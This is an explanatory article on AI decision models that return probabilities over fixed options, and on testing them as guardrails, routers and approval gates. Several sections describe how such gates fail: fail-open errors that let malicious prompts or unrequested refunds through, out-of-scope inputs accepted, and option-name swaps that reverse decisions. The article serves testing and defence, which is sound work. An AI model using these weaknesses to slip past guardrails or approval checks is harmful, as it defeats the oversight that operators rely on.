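# Decision models that answer without written reasoning: how they fail as guardrails, routers and approval gates, and how to test them

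## What a decision model is and where it is used

A decision model is an AI model that reads an input and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It generates no text. For example, a program might send it a customer's email with the question "Which team should handle this?" and the answers "billing", "technical" and "sales". The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1. The program might then forward the email to billing, or send it to a person if no answer has a high enough probability.

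Researchers also call these systems typed decision models. The other common name, System One model, comes from TypeSafe AI, a start-up that borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe AI released a commercial model called Jev on 15 September 2026, and within weeks OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Perplexity and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had products of the same kind.

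Most of the demand comes from software that has to settle many small questions. An AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, must repeatedly decide whether to continue, retry or ask a person. Each call to the model costs little, but the total cost and waiting time grow with the number of calls, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). An ordinary language model answers by writing a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the program must then parse that reply. A decision model answers without writing a reply, so it also gives up the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Models do worse on some tasks without it.

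### The request and the answer

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the 28 papers on Jev and similar models that appeared in the first nine days after Jev's release, and gives the clearest definition of the interface. The caller sends an input, called the state, and one or more questions. Each question has an instruction and its own options, and each option may have a short written definition. The model returns probabilities for those options only. The caller can change the options with every request, whereas a conventional classifier learns a fixed set of labels in training. When a request contains several questions, the model answers each without seeing its answers to the others.

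The makers mostly offer the same three types of question. In a choice question, the model selects one option from an unordered list. In a score question, it selects a position on an ordered scale. In a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls "noul" and OpenAI calls "predicate", it estimates the probability that a statement is true.

Snowflake, a data-platform company with a decision model in private preview, has published a full request and response that uses all three. The input is a support ticket, and the request asks which team should handle it, how frustrated the customer appears and whether the message conveys urgency. Rounded to three decimals, the response was:

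| Question | Type | Probabilities | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | choice | billing 0.954, technical 0.029, sales 0.017 | billing, "confidence" 0.931 |
| How frustrated? | score | calm 0.015, frustrated but civil 0.180, very angry 0.806 | 1.791, "confidence" 0.708 |
| Urgent? | yes/no | yes 0.881 | 0.881 |

The score of 1.791 is an average of the three levels, which count as 0, 1 and 2, weighted by their probabilities: 0 × 0.015 + 1 × 0.180 + 2 × 0.806. Different probabilities can produce the same score. For example, a customer rated "frustrated but civil" with certainty gets a score of 1, and so does a customer with a 50% probability of being "calm" and a 50% probability of being "very angry". A program that acts on scores should therefore use the probabilities as well.

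The answer to a yes/no question is always the probability of yes. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a request in which Jev answered "Is the customer asking for a refund?" with 0.07, which means a 93% probability of no. A low number is a firm no, and a program that treats it as uncertain will send the wrong cases to a person.

In the plain sense, and in much of the research, "confidence" is the probability of the top option. Snowflake's "confidence" field gives a lower value, 0.931 where the top probability is 0.954. Both values in the example fit one formula exactly. With K options and a top probability p, confidence is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), which is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when the model puts all the probability on one. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives an example for OpenAI's product with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93, which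 would fit the same formula with three or four options. TypeSafe's confidence value also summarizes how concentrated the probabilities are, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. A rule such as "act above 0.9" therefore changes meaning depending on which field it is applied to. Under Snowflake's formula, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a top probability of 0.95 with two options, 0.933 with three and 0.91 with ten.

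The products differ in how much input they accept. Jev allows up to 255 options per question, and Snowflake's preview allows 32. Jev reads at most 64,000 tokens, and irrelevant material in the input lowers its accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. OpenAI's general release takes up to 400 questions in one request, twice the earlier limit. OpenAI also lets developers include text, images (such as a reference picture) or JSON data in a question's instruction.

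### From scores to probabilities

Inside the model, each option first receives a score, which can be any number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total:

P(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Suppose a content filter has the options allow, block and review, and the model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.665 for allow, 0.245 for block and 0.090 for review.

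The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities, because the common factor cancels when the function divides by the total. So the softmax can give "allow" a probability of 0.665 whether "allow" fits the input well or fits it badly but better than the other options.

The scores can come from an ordinary language model. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) number the options in the prompt and start the model's reply with a fixed phrase that ends in an opening bracket, so that only an option's number and a closing bracket remain to be written. They score each option by adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of that ending, without having the model write it. The closing bracket keeps option 1 from being confused with the beginning of option 12. The model reads the long prompt once. Because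 the program knows all the endings in advance, it can then score them in parallel, which takes only one to three short further steps even with more than 150 options.

The final numbers from this recipe don't show how much probability the language model gave the three endings in total. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.1000, 0.0368 and 0.0135 and spreads the remaining 85% over other continuations. The softmax turns the three probabilities into the familiar 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A caller who sees only the final numbers cannot tell this case from one in which the three endings had nearly all of the probability.

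The interface therefore guarantees that an answer comes from the list. Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev never makes type errors and "can't hallucinate". The claim about types holds by construction, because a program that offers allow, block and review will always receive one of those three answers. The claim about hallucination holds only if the word means inventing text, since a model can still return a valid but wrong answer, such as "allow" for a malicious request. Tom's Hardware noted that Jev can misclassify, be fooled by adversarial attacks and answer the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning. TypeSafe published nine known failure modes on launch day, according to the newsletter AI Central.

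The softmax turns any three scores into three numbers that add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that these probabilities are right. In a calibrated model, answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Calibration depends on how the model was trained, and it has to be measured.

### How open models read out an answer, and what is known about Jev

Outsiders can examine the open models, and Tang and Zheng found three documented ways, which they call readouts, to get a score for each option.

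- **Answer-token scores.** A text-generating model stops at the point where its answer would begin, and the program compares only the tokens that stand for options, often letters. Li and Wagle's method belongs here. Readouts that use single letters run out at 26 options or fewer.
- **A marker per option.** The program places a special marker next to each option in the input, and the model scores the marker after reading everything around it. Laya, an open model from the company ConvAI Innovations, works this way.
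- **Pooled option text.** The model averages its internal representation over all the words of an option's name and definition, and scores the average. One of the several models called Open-Jev does this.

The choice of readout seems to have little effect on accuracy. Tang and Zheng describe one controlled comparison in which Yu and Yao trained the same model on the same data, once with a dedicated decision layer and once with the ordinary language-model output. The dedicated layer did not improve average accuracy. However, a version with a fixed number of answer slots, trained on at most four options, did much worse on questions with eight. The readout may have more effect on how much the answer changes when a developer renames an option.

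A model can score the options together or one at a time, and this choice also matters. Li and Wagle compared the two approaches on JevBench, a public test set of 231 questions, using models built on the same base model. Scoring all options in one prompt gave 81.4% correct answers, while a community model that scores each option in isolation gave 76.2%. Isolated scoring works less well when the options need to be compared, as with "closest match" or "none of the above".

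Nobody outside TypeSafe can place Jev among these designs, because the company has not published Jev's architecture, its training data or the reward used in training. TypeSafe says that Jev is neither small nor a language model, and that it uses a new architecture, a sampler that produces all outputs in parallel and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. For questions with many options, the company says Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice among them. None of the 28 early papers tested this two-stage procedure.

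Researchers can observe Jev's behaviour only from outside. Tang and Zheng collected two findings that matter to anyone writing code around it. First, an identical repeat of a run changed 4 of 510 labels, so the same request can get different answers. Second, Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, with no zero in 2.4 million answers. A threshold of 0.995 would therefore have the same effect as one of 1.00.

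Decision models build on older ideas. Zero-shot classifiers, small models that score whatever labels the caller supplies at run time, existed years before Jev. So did label-likelihood classification, which GPT-3 made popular and which uses an ordinary language model as a classifier by reading the probability of each option's token. Rerankers, which search engines use to sort results, ask a model a yes/no question ("is this document relevant to this query?") and sort by the probability of yes. Who first designed Jev's architecture is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* reported that Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, the founder of ConvAI Innovations, says he designed it a year earlier and points to a March 2025 paper on estimating probabilities in sales conversations. Neither side can claim the basic idea, because the older methods already used it.

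Tang and Zheng conclude that the typed interface has so far shown no accuracy advantage of its own over comparable label-likelihood readouts. Li and Wagle got 81.4% on JevBench from an unmodified four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same score it got when it wrote out its answers in the usual way. A team that already runs an open language model can therefore get a baseline with a short script, and a purchased decision model ought to beat that baseline on the team's own cases. The hosted products have a clearer case on speed and cost.

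### The main products

The prices and speeds below are the makers' own claims. The figures for Jev come from Almeida, the OpenAI price comes from Mynavi News, and the figures for Cloudflare, Perplexity and AWS come from AI Central, which reports what the companies announced. Prices are per million input tokens, and none of the hosted products with a listed price charges for output.

| Product | Released (2026) | Price | Claimed response time | Basis |
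|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 15 September | $0.042 | 70–500 ms | undisclosed |
| Decisions API (OpenAI) | preview 29 September, beta 6 October, general release 22 October | $0.10; $0.01 for cached input | about 150 ms at preview | GPT-6 Luna |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 1 October | open weights | 38.8 ms median for the smaller Clef-flash | Qwen 3.8-27B; Qwen 3.5-9B for Clef-flash |
| pplx-decider-v1-27b (Perplexity) | 1 October | $0.04; open weights | no figure | a fine-tuned open model |
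| Strands Decider 2B (AWS) | 1 October | runs on the user's hardware | about 115 ms on one consumer graphics card | Qwen3.5-2B |

Microsoft also has a model, which Tom's Hardware lists as Microsoft Decision. Fastino Labs released GLiNER2.5-Decide, a 340-million-parameter model that runs on an ordinary processor, on 24 September, and Liquid AI followed with its hosted d1 on 29 September. By the time OpenAI opened its product to all customers, two newer models, Liquid's D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1, led two public rankings in which OpenAI stood eighth and fourteenth, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relayed TechCrunch. Snowflake claims the best score of 72 models in its own run of a third index, on the 29 benchmarks that fit its interface. The top place depends so much on the list that a ranking is little more than a reason to try a model.

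"Open weights" means that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. For a gate that handles private messages, this can matter more than price. AWS changed its base model the most, replacing the part that generates text with a small selection layer of about one million parameters. OpenAI took an existing small language model and restricted it to the developer's questions. Its head of API, Nikunj Handa, said the team had retuned Luna for speed and cut the delay in some tasks from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds.

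At these prices, the model is rarely the main expense. A service that checks a million messages a day, at 500 tokens each including the question and options, sends 500 million tokens a day. That costs $21 with Jev, $20 with Perplexity's hosted model and $50 with OpenAI's, before any discount for cached input. OpenAI charges separately for writing to the cache, so the discount saves money only when many requests share the same long instructions.

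The speed claims are worth testing from the place where the gate will run. Almeida says TypeSafe generally ran its published evaluations from laptops on the West Coast of the United States, where its servers also are. Jevals lists a median of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev, at the slow end of the company's range. Researchers who used Jev to label contracts measured 1.15 seconds for one label and 1.22 seconds for all 17 labels at once, well outside the range. They cautioned that network and serving overhead may explain why the two times are so close. Whatever the cause, these times are a reason to put all the questions about one input into one request.

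### Guardrails, routers and approval gates

A gate is the point in a program where the model's answer determines what happens next. There are three kinds, which differ in what the program does with the answer.

A guardrail allows or blocks content or a request. *150 毫秒极速响应* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives content moderation as a use for OpenAI's product. The model reads a post and chooses whether to allow it, limit its reach or send it to a human reviewer. A guardrail can also check a prompt before it reaches a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply before it reaches the user.

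A router chooses which model, tool, queue or team handles a request. In the example from TuttoTech, a customer writes that a shop charged them twice for an order, the model gives billing a probability of 0.95, and the program forwards the message to billing. If the probability is below a threshold set by the developer, a person sorts the message instead. Snowflake suggests using its decision model to judge how much reasoning a request needs, so that only hard requests go to a large, expensive model.

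An approval gate determines whether an action may proceed or must wait for a person. For example, a company's AI support agent might propose a $2,000 refund. The program then sends the decision model two questions, whether the customer requested a refund and whether company policy covers it. If both answers are a clear yes, the payment goes out. Otherwise, an employee reviews it. AWS built Strands Decider for a similar check. Before an agent runs a tool, the model answers yes or no to whether the call's arguments are valid and whether the call comes too early. This check becomes an approval gate if calls that fail it are sent to a person.

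The early record consists mostly of experiments, so it is hard to tell how common each kind is in practice. Of the 28 papers in Tang and Zheng's review, 24 used a decision model for a task. In 11 of these, the model replaced a single step in a fixed pipeline, such as recognizing what a user wants. In six, it judged or screened material from elsewhere, such as phone calls that might be scams. In four, it controlled a sequence of actions, and in three, it labelled data for research. Of the remaining four papers, three tested for specific weaknesses and one looked at public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

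Fourteen of these 24 studies report no way to handle doubtful cases. Only six passed cases to a stronger model or a person because the decision model's confidence was low, although the makers advertise the probabilities for that use. Companies running commercial trials have so far reported mainly on speed. For example, the language-learning company Speak used OpenAI's product to cut the time between actions in its AI tutor from 1.4 seconds to 0.13 seconds, according to UA.News.

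Every gate can make two kinds of error. In a fail-open error, the gate allows something it should have stopped. For example, a guardrail passes a malicious prompt, or an approval gate lets the agent pay a refund that nobody asked for. In a fail-closed error, the gate stops something it should have allowed, so a customer with a harmless question is refused, or an employee has to approve a routine action. Many of a router's mistakes are neither, because the message just goes to the wrong queue. The terms apply to a router when one of its destinations holds the request back, such as a queue for suspected fraud. Engineers also say that a system "fails open" when a component stops responding and the program continues without it. A gate fails open in this sense if the program treats a timeout as "allow".

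The same model output can lead to either error, depending on the rule the program applies to it. In the earlier scores, the model gave "allow" a probability of 0.665. A program that takes the top option lets the request through, which is a fail-open error if the request was an attack. A program that requires at least 0.9 to allow a request blocks it, which is a fail-closed error if the request was harmless.

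For the same reason, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a gate. If 10 of 1,000 requests are attacks, a guardrail that allows everything is right 99% of the time, but all ten of its errors are fail-open. Most operators would prefer a guardrail that stops all ten attacks along with 40 harmless requests, even though it is right only 96% of the time.

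## Defining the labels and handling inputs that fit none of them

A team needs inputs with known correct answers to count a gate's fail-open and fail-closed errors. To get them, people have to write the list of labels and apply it to real cases. It helps to do this before choosing a model, because the team can then use the same cases to compare models, correct their probabilities and set the threshold.

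### Writing the list and labelling real cases

Each label should correspond to one action the program will take. To choose the labels, a team can read a few hundred recent messages and note the right action for each. If invoice questions and payment questions both go to the billing team, they should share a label, because separating them would only give people and models another distinction to get wrong. Each label also needs a definition of a sentence or two and a rule for borderline cases, such as labeling a message "technical" when a customer can't pay because the website crashes.

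The test cases should be a random sample of the traffic that will reach the gate, taken over a long enough period to include busy and quiet days. If an older filter already blocks some requests, the sample has to be taken before that filter, or it will leave out requests the guardrail should stop.

If 1% of requests are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about ten, and a guardrail that stops nine of those ten could have a true rate anywhere between 56% and almost 100%. The team therefore also needs extra attacks from incident reports and old logs. It should keep these separate from the random sample, because they change the proportion of attacks. Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 5% of harmless requests. In a test set that is half attacks, 95% of the requests it stops are attacks. In traffic with 1% attacks, only 15% are, because out of 10,000 requests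 it stops 90 attacks and 495 harmless requests.

Two people should label each case independently, without seeing the model's answer, which could bias them. Their raw agreement can mislead when one label dominates. Suppose they each label the same 200 requests and block 20, and they agree on 184, or 92%. Two people who each blocked 10% at random would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed on only 12 of the 28 requests that at least one of them blocked, and these are the requests that matter most.

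A third person can settle each disagreement, but the reason for the disagreement is more useful than the ruling. Many disagreements arise because the definition doesn't cover the case, and the team can fix these by rewriting the definition and relabeling the affected cases. Others remain because reasonable people differ. The team should mark these cases and keep them, since dropping them makes the test easier than real traffic. If both labels are acceptable, the case can have both. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes a design for small decision models, does the same in training by allowing a target to be a set of accepted options.

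The team then splits the labelled cases into three sets: a tuning set for rewriting definitions and questions, a calibration set for correcting probabilities and choosing the threshold, and a final test set for estimating error rates once nothing else will change. Messages from one customer or one email thread belong in the same set, because near-copies in two sets make the gate look more accurate than it is. If someone changes the gate after looking at the final test results, that set has become a tuning set, and the team needs a new test set.

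Even after careful calibration, a threshold can wrongly reject more cases in the final test than it did in the calibration set. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) chose thresholds that wrongly rejected at most 5% of cases in a calibration set of 80 pairs. On new cases from the same task, sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, Jev's threshold wrongly rejected 7.1%.

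### What synthetic cases and public benchmarks measure

Teams without enough real cases often have a language model write synthetic ones. These help teams try out definitions and cover rare situations, but their labels are only as reliable as their source. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested several models on typed-decisions, a synthetic benchmark of invoices, customer-service messages, security incidents and agent logs. Its reference labels are the consensus of three answers from a small language model, the teacher. Jev agreed with these labels on 73.2% of decisions, about as often as fresh answers from the teacher agreed with labels of this kind (73.5%, according to the benchmark's documentation). Because the score measures agreement with the teacher's answers, it gives little idea of how often either model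 is right.

Some public benchmarks have better labels, but a model's developers may have trained it on them. Rafe and Das found a clear case in decider-2b, an open decision model (not AWS's Strands Decider 2B). Its published training data include the training portion of a corpus of social-media posts that express one of six emotions. On that corpus, decider-2b got 80.3% right and Jev 50.4%. The researchers then asked both models the same question about 492 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which decider-2b had not trained on. This time decider-2b scored 61.8% and Jev 60.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

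Memorized answers don't explain the earlier lead, because decider-2b also scored 80.3% on the 468 of 498 test posts that were not in the training portion. Rafe and Das attribute the lead to exposure to the corpus and its way of assigning labels. The corpus takes its labels from hashtags, while GoEmotions takes them from several people who read each comment. So deleting duplicates from a benchmark does not remove the advantage of having trained on similar cases labelled the same way.

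Exposure doesn't always help this much. The developers of Kev-9B, another open decision model, list the online-banking benchmark Banking77 among its training data, yet its lead of 2.8 percentage points over Jev on that benchmark could be due to chance. Neither TypeSafe nor ConvAI Innovations, the maker of Laya, has released its training data, so buyers can't correct for any exposure. A team's own recent traffic is the safest test, because the developers are unlikely to have trained on it.

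### Why an input outside the list still gets an answer

Some inputs will fit none of the labels, however carefully a team writes its list. If a journalist asks for an interview, a router whose only labels are billing, technical and sales still ranks one of them first.

The top probability can be high even when none of the labels fits the input. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev and Liquid's d1 on lists with no correct option. Both models answered every list, with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. OpenAI's model can refuse a question and return no probabilities, so a program that uses it needs a rule for refusals.

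At best, the number for an option is the probability that this option is right if one of the options is right. The probability that matters to the gate has a second factor:

P(option is right) = P(option is right, given that some option on the list is right) × P(some option on the list is right)

Suppose the model returns 0.95 for sales, but there is only a 40% chance that the message belongs to any of the three teams. The probability that sales is right is then 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The returned probabilities don't include an estimate of the 40%, so the gate has to get it another way.

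### Cases without exactly one right label

A message can be hard to label because no label fits it, the labels overlap, two labels apply to it, or it is too vague to decide. The labellers should record which of these problems they see, because each problem needs a different fix.

If interview requests arrive every week, the list needs a "press" label. If they are rare, the gate needs a way to reject them. Some programs build a new list for each input by searching a catalogue, and the search can leave out the right label. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* tested this kind of search on CLINC-150, a public dataset of virtual assistant requests covering 150 intents (things a user may want). A keyword search put the right intent in its top two for 269 of 300 requests and in its top ten for 295.

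Overlapping labels split the probability between them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that when researchers added a paraphrase of an option to Jev's list, the two shared the original option's probability. If "refund" had 0.92 and someone adds "money back", each might get 0.46, and a program that acts above 0.9 would stop acting. The researchers advise keeping the list fixed and removing near-duplicates. If other software requires two labels for the same action, the program can add their probabilities before applying the threshold.

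When a customer reports a double charge and a broken login in one email, two labels apply, but a choice question tends to favour one of them heavily. In an example from Munot, Jev had to choose, from a list of ten, every passage that helps answer whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The answer requires both players' birth dates, which are in separate passages, but Jev gave 0.93 to Rubin's passage and 0.07 to Sharapova's. Across three models and three datasets, the average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right options was 55 to 74 percentage points. Differences in relevance can't explain all of this gap, because the average was still 17 to 79 points when Munot listed five identical copies of a right option under random names.

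A program therefore can't find all the right labels by taking every option above an ordinary threshold. It could instead ask a separate yes/no question for each label, but in eight of Munot's nine comparisons this recovered the exact set of right options less often than the list did, even with the best threshold for each method. If the gate can act on only one label, a precedence rule is simpler. For example, the definition of billing can include any message about a double charge, whatever else the message mentions.

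Finally, a message like "It still doesn't work" probably should go to one of the teams, but nobody can tell which from those four words, so "none of these" would be the wrong label. An option such as "not enough information" lets the program ask the customer for details.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify such cases. Rafe and Das asked models to predict whether a discussion between Wikipedia editors would later turn into a personal attack, as half of them did. Jev was right 55.8% of the time, and a classifier trained for this task reached only 59.2%, so the text probably didn't contain enough information to predict the outcome. Yet Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by 36.5 points on average.

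### Three ways to turn an input away

TypeSafe recommends adding an option such as "other" or "none of the above". Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, found that this worked for refund-policy and eligibility questions but usually failed for arithmetic. They gave Jev 64 cases of each of the first two kinds, once with the right answer on the list and once without it, and Jev answered all of them correctly. In arithmetic, Jev found the right answer to 99 of 100 problems when the list contained it, but chose None for only 7 of 100 when the list did not. For example, when asked for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, with the options 642, 639, 644 and None, Jev chose 639.

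Renaming the option made almost no difference, but the distance between the numbers mattered. In a similar test about stock levels, Jev rejected 20% of lists when the wrong options were at most 5 away from the right answer, and 88% when they were 195 to 200 away. Jev also tended to give None a higher probability when the right answer was missing, even if another option still had the highest probability. Zhong and colleagues therefore rejected a list whenever the probability of None exceeded a threshold they had chosen using separate problems. This raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, and Jev still found 97% of the right answers when the list contained them.

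Ordinary language models also vary in how readily they use a "none of the above" option. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), four of them sorted documents into 16 categories or "none of the above". They chose "none of the above" for 3.1% to 64.2% of the documents that belonged to no category, depending on the model and the prompt.

A separate yes/no question, such as "Is this message about a payment, a technical fault or a purchase?", can check whether a message is in scope before the program reads its label. The program can send both questions in one request, so it needs no extra call. The arithmetic tests offer some support for this. When Zhong and colleagues asked a yes/no question about each candidate number, Jev correctly rejected all three on 99% of the lists without a right answer. However, each of those questions covered a single option, while a scope question must describe everything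 the gate handles, and broad descriptions can be hard to apply. Rafe and Das found that Jev picked the right one of 150 intents for 91.3% of CLINC-150 requests, but the right one of ten broad domains for only 70.3%.

The program can reject every input whose top option has a probability below a threshold, without any change to the question. This works only if the model spreads its probability across the options when none fits, and Munot's averages show that it often doesn't. The rule also rejects some in-scope inputs, because overlapping labels can lower the top probability too.

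### The CLINC-150 results

Rafe and Das tested the threshold with and without an added option, using 600 requests that fit one of the 150 intents (in-scope) and 200 that fit none (out-of-scope). They measured how well the top probability separates the two groups with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen in-scope request has a higher top probability than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one, with ties counting half. For example, if two in-scope requests have top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 and two out-of-scope requests have 0.85 and 0.40, the in-scope request has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

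The researchers then set each model's threshold using other requests, aiming for at most 5% errors among the in-scope requests that the gate answers. "Accepted" in the table means the gate sent an out-of-scope request to one of the 150 intents.

| Model | AUROC | In-scope requests answered, threshold only | Out-of-scope accepted, threshold only | Out-of-scope accepted, threshold and added option |
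|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.921 | 92% | 31.0% | 19.5% |
| Kev-9B | 0.933 | 61% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 0.923 | 66% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| decider-2b | 0.885 | 77% | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (label-likelihood baseline) | 0.932 | 87% | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Jev and Kev-9B separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests about equally well, yet Jev's gate accepted twenty times the share of out-of-scope requests that Kev-9B's did. This is because the thresholds were set to meet a target for in-scope errors. Jev already gets 91.3% of in-scope requests right, so it can meet the target by rejecting only the 8% it is least sure about, and it still accepts many out-of-scope requests. Kev-9B gets 85.0% right and has to reject 39% of in-scope requests, using a threshold that also rejects nearly all out-of-scope ones. A threshold set for in-scope errors must therefore be tested separately on out-of-scope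 inputs.

Adding an "out of scope" option reduced the share of out-of-scope requests that Jev sent to a wrong handler, without reducing the share of in-scope requests it answered. In a service with 500 out-of-scope requests a day, the number sent to a wrong handler would fall from about 155 to 98. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the misrouted share run from 14% to 50% without the option and from 7% to 31% with it. Jev chose the option for 58.5% of out-of-scope requests and 0.3% of in-scope ones. Kev-9B chose it for 84.0% and 4.7%, while decider-2b chose it for only 13.0% of out-of-scope requests. The option is worth adding, but a team has to check that its model uses it.

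DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder (a model that reads text but generates none), achieved the best separation, 0.989, after the researchers trained it on CLINC-150's own labelled requests. A team can get this advantage only if it has enough labelled traffic and a stable list of labels.

A model can also have a high rejection rate because it rejects requests it should accept. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, Laya received ten candidate intents and a "none" option for each request. It rejected 99.0% of out-of-scope requests, but also 48.8% of requests whose right intent was on the list. Jev rejected 75.0% of out-of-scope requests and 3.1% of those whose right intent was on the list.

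Compared with these results, a small trial by the consultancy Thoughtworks is limited evidence. Its author asked Laya to sort documents into legal, medical, finance and technology, and included some cooking recipes and a poem. The top probabilities for the recipes and the poem fell below the threshold, so the program marked them "uncategorized". The author doesn't say how many of these documents there were, and a poem is much further from the four domains than a typical stray request is from a virtual assistant's 150 intents. The margins were also thin in a separate comparison on six documents with a threshold of 0.55. Laya's five right answers had probabilities from 0.553 to 0.664, and a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected two of them.

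### The label-removal test

A team can test for a label-set gap with cases it already has. It removes one label from the list, leaves the rest of the question unchanged, and sends the cases that belong to the missing label. Every case the gate accepts is an error, unless the labellers decide that another option also fits. The team then restores the label, sends the same cases again and counts how many the gate rejects, because a gate that rejects everything would pass the first test. The team repeats this for each label.

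*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* kept the list the same length by replacing the right label with a wrong one. This version of the test used 300 CLINC-150 requests, with five intents and a "none" option. When the right intent was missing, Jev accepted 36.3% of requests and Laya accepted 14.0%. When it was present, Jev wrongly rejected 3.3% and Laya wrongly rejected 27.7%.

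A model's accuracy when the right label is listed doesn't predict how well it rejects cases when that label is missing. On the encyclopedia task with 13 categories, Jev chose the right label in 97.4% of cases when it was listed, and Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, in 96.9%. When the right label was missing, Jev rejected 82.4% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B only 25.0%. A rejection threshold also doesn't carry over from one question to another. A threshold that worked for Jev on encyclopedia entries wrongly rejected 69.3% of cases when the researchers used it for emotions.

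With only 30 test cases, a gate that accepts none of them could still have a true acceptance rate of almost 10%. The test set also needs some real out-of-scope inputs, because the model can reject them at a different rate from inputs whose label was removed. With five intents on the list, Jev rejected 77.0% of true out-of-scope requests but only 63.7% of requests whose label was removed. A yes/no gate has no label to remove, so testing it requires real out-of-scope inputs.

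How serious the accepted cases are depends on where they went. If a router sends them to sales, someone usually just has to forward an email. If an approval gate sends them to "approve", the program needs a "none of these" option that sends such cases to a person, and the team should run the test again before the gate handles real payments.

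## Wording the question and its options

Once a team has settled its labels, it has to write the question and give each option a name and a definition. Two versions that mean the same thing to a person can get different answers from a decision model, because the model computes its scores from the text of the request, including the instruction and the names, definitions and order of the options. Training only partly teaches a model to ignore edits that don't change the meaning. Tang and Zheng cite research from before Jev in which the probabilities of ordinary language models shifted with the wording of the labels and the order of the options.

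### Option names can override definitions

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows an option's name or its definition when the two disagree. The test used 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer-service conversations. In the normal version, "yes" might be defined as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" as "No human attention is warranted". In the swapped version, the researchers exchanged the two names but kept the definitions in place. After the swap, a model that follows the definitions will make the same decision by returning the other name, while a model that follows the names will return the same name and so reverse its decision.

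Swapping the names "yes" and "no" between the two options reversed 32.5% of Jev's decisions and 76.9% of Laya's. It reversed 19.5% of Open-Jev's decisions on a larger set of 1,800 questions. When the options were named 0 and 1, the same swap changed only 2.1% of Jev's decisions and 6.5% of Laya's, so the meaning of "yes" and "no" caused most of the reversals.

The swap also worsened the ranking of the cases. The AUROC, which here measures how well cases whose right answer is yes are separated from cases whose right answer is no, fell from 0.815 to 0.581 for Jev and from 0.938 to 0.232 for Laya. A value below 0.5 means the model ranks the cases in the wrong direction, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

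Sun and colleagues suggest that Open-Jev may have reversed fewer decisions than Laya because its readout averages over an option's whole text, which gives a one-word name little weight beside a long definition. The evidence is weak, because Open-Jev was right only about 60% of the time before any swap and may favour one definition regardless of the input. It also changed 26% of its decisions when the names were A and B.

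Rafe and Das found an even larger effect for Jev. Swapping the names reversed 50.5% of its answers to the yes/no questions in typed-decisions, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31. Part of the difference may be because Sun and colleagues left out 600 questions from the same benchmark in which the definitions themselves begin with "yes" or "no". Four open decision models, including Kev-9B and decider-2b, reversed only 4.2% to 6.5% of their answers. Some of the base models they were built on reversed up to 100% on a different task, so training can remove most of the problem.

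A developer can accidentally attach "yes" to a definition that means no by changing a question from "Does the policy cover this refund?" to "Does a person need to check this refund?" and leaving the old definitions in place. Some option names are also ambiguous. In a fraud check, "positive" could mean that the payment is fine or that the check found fraud.

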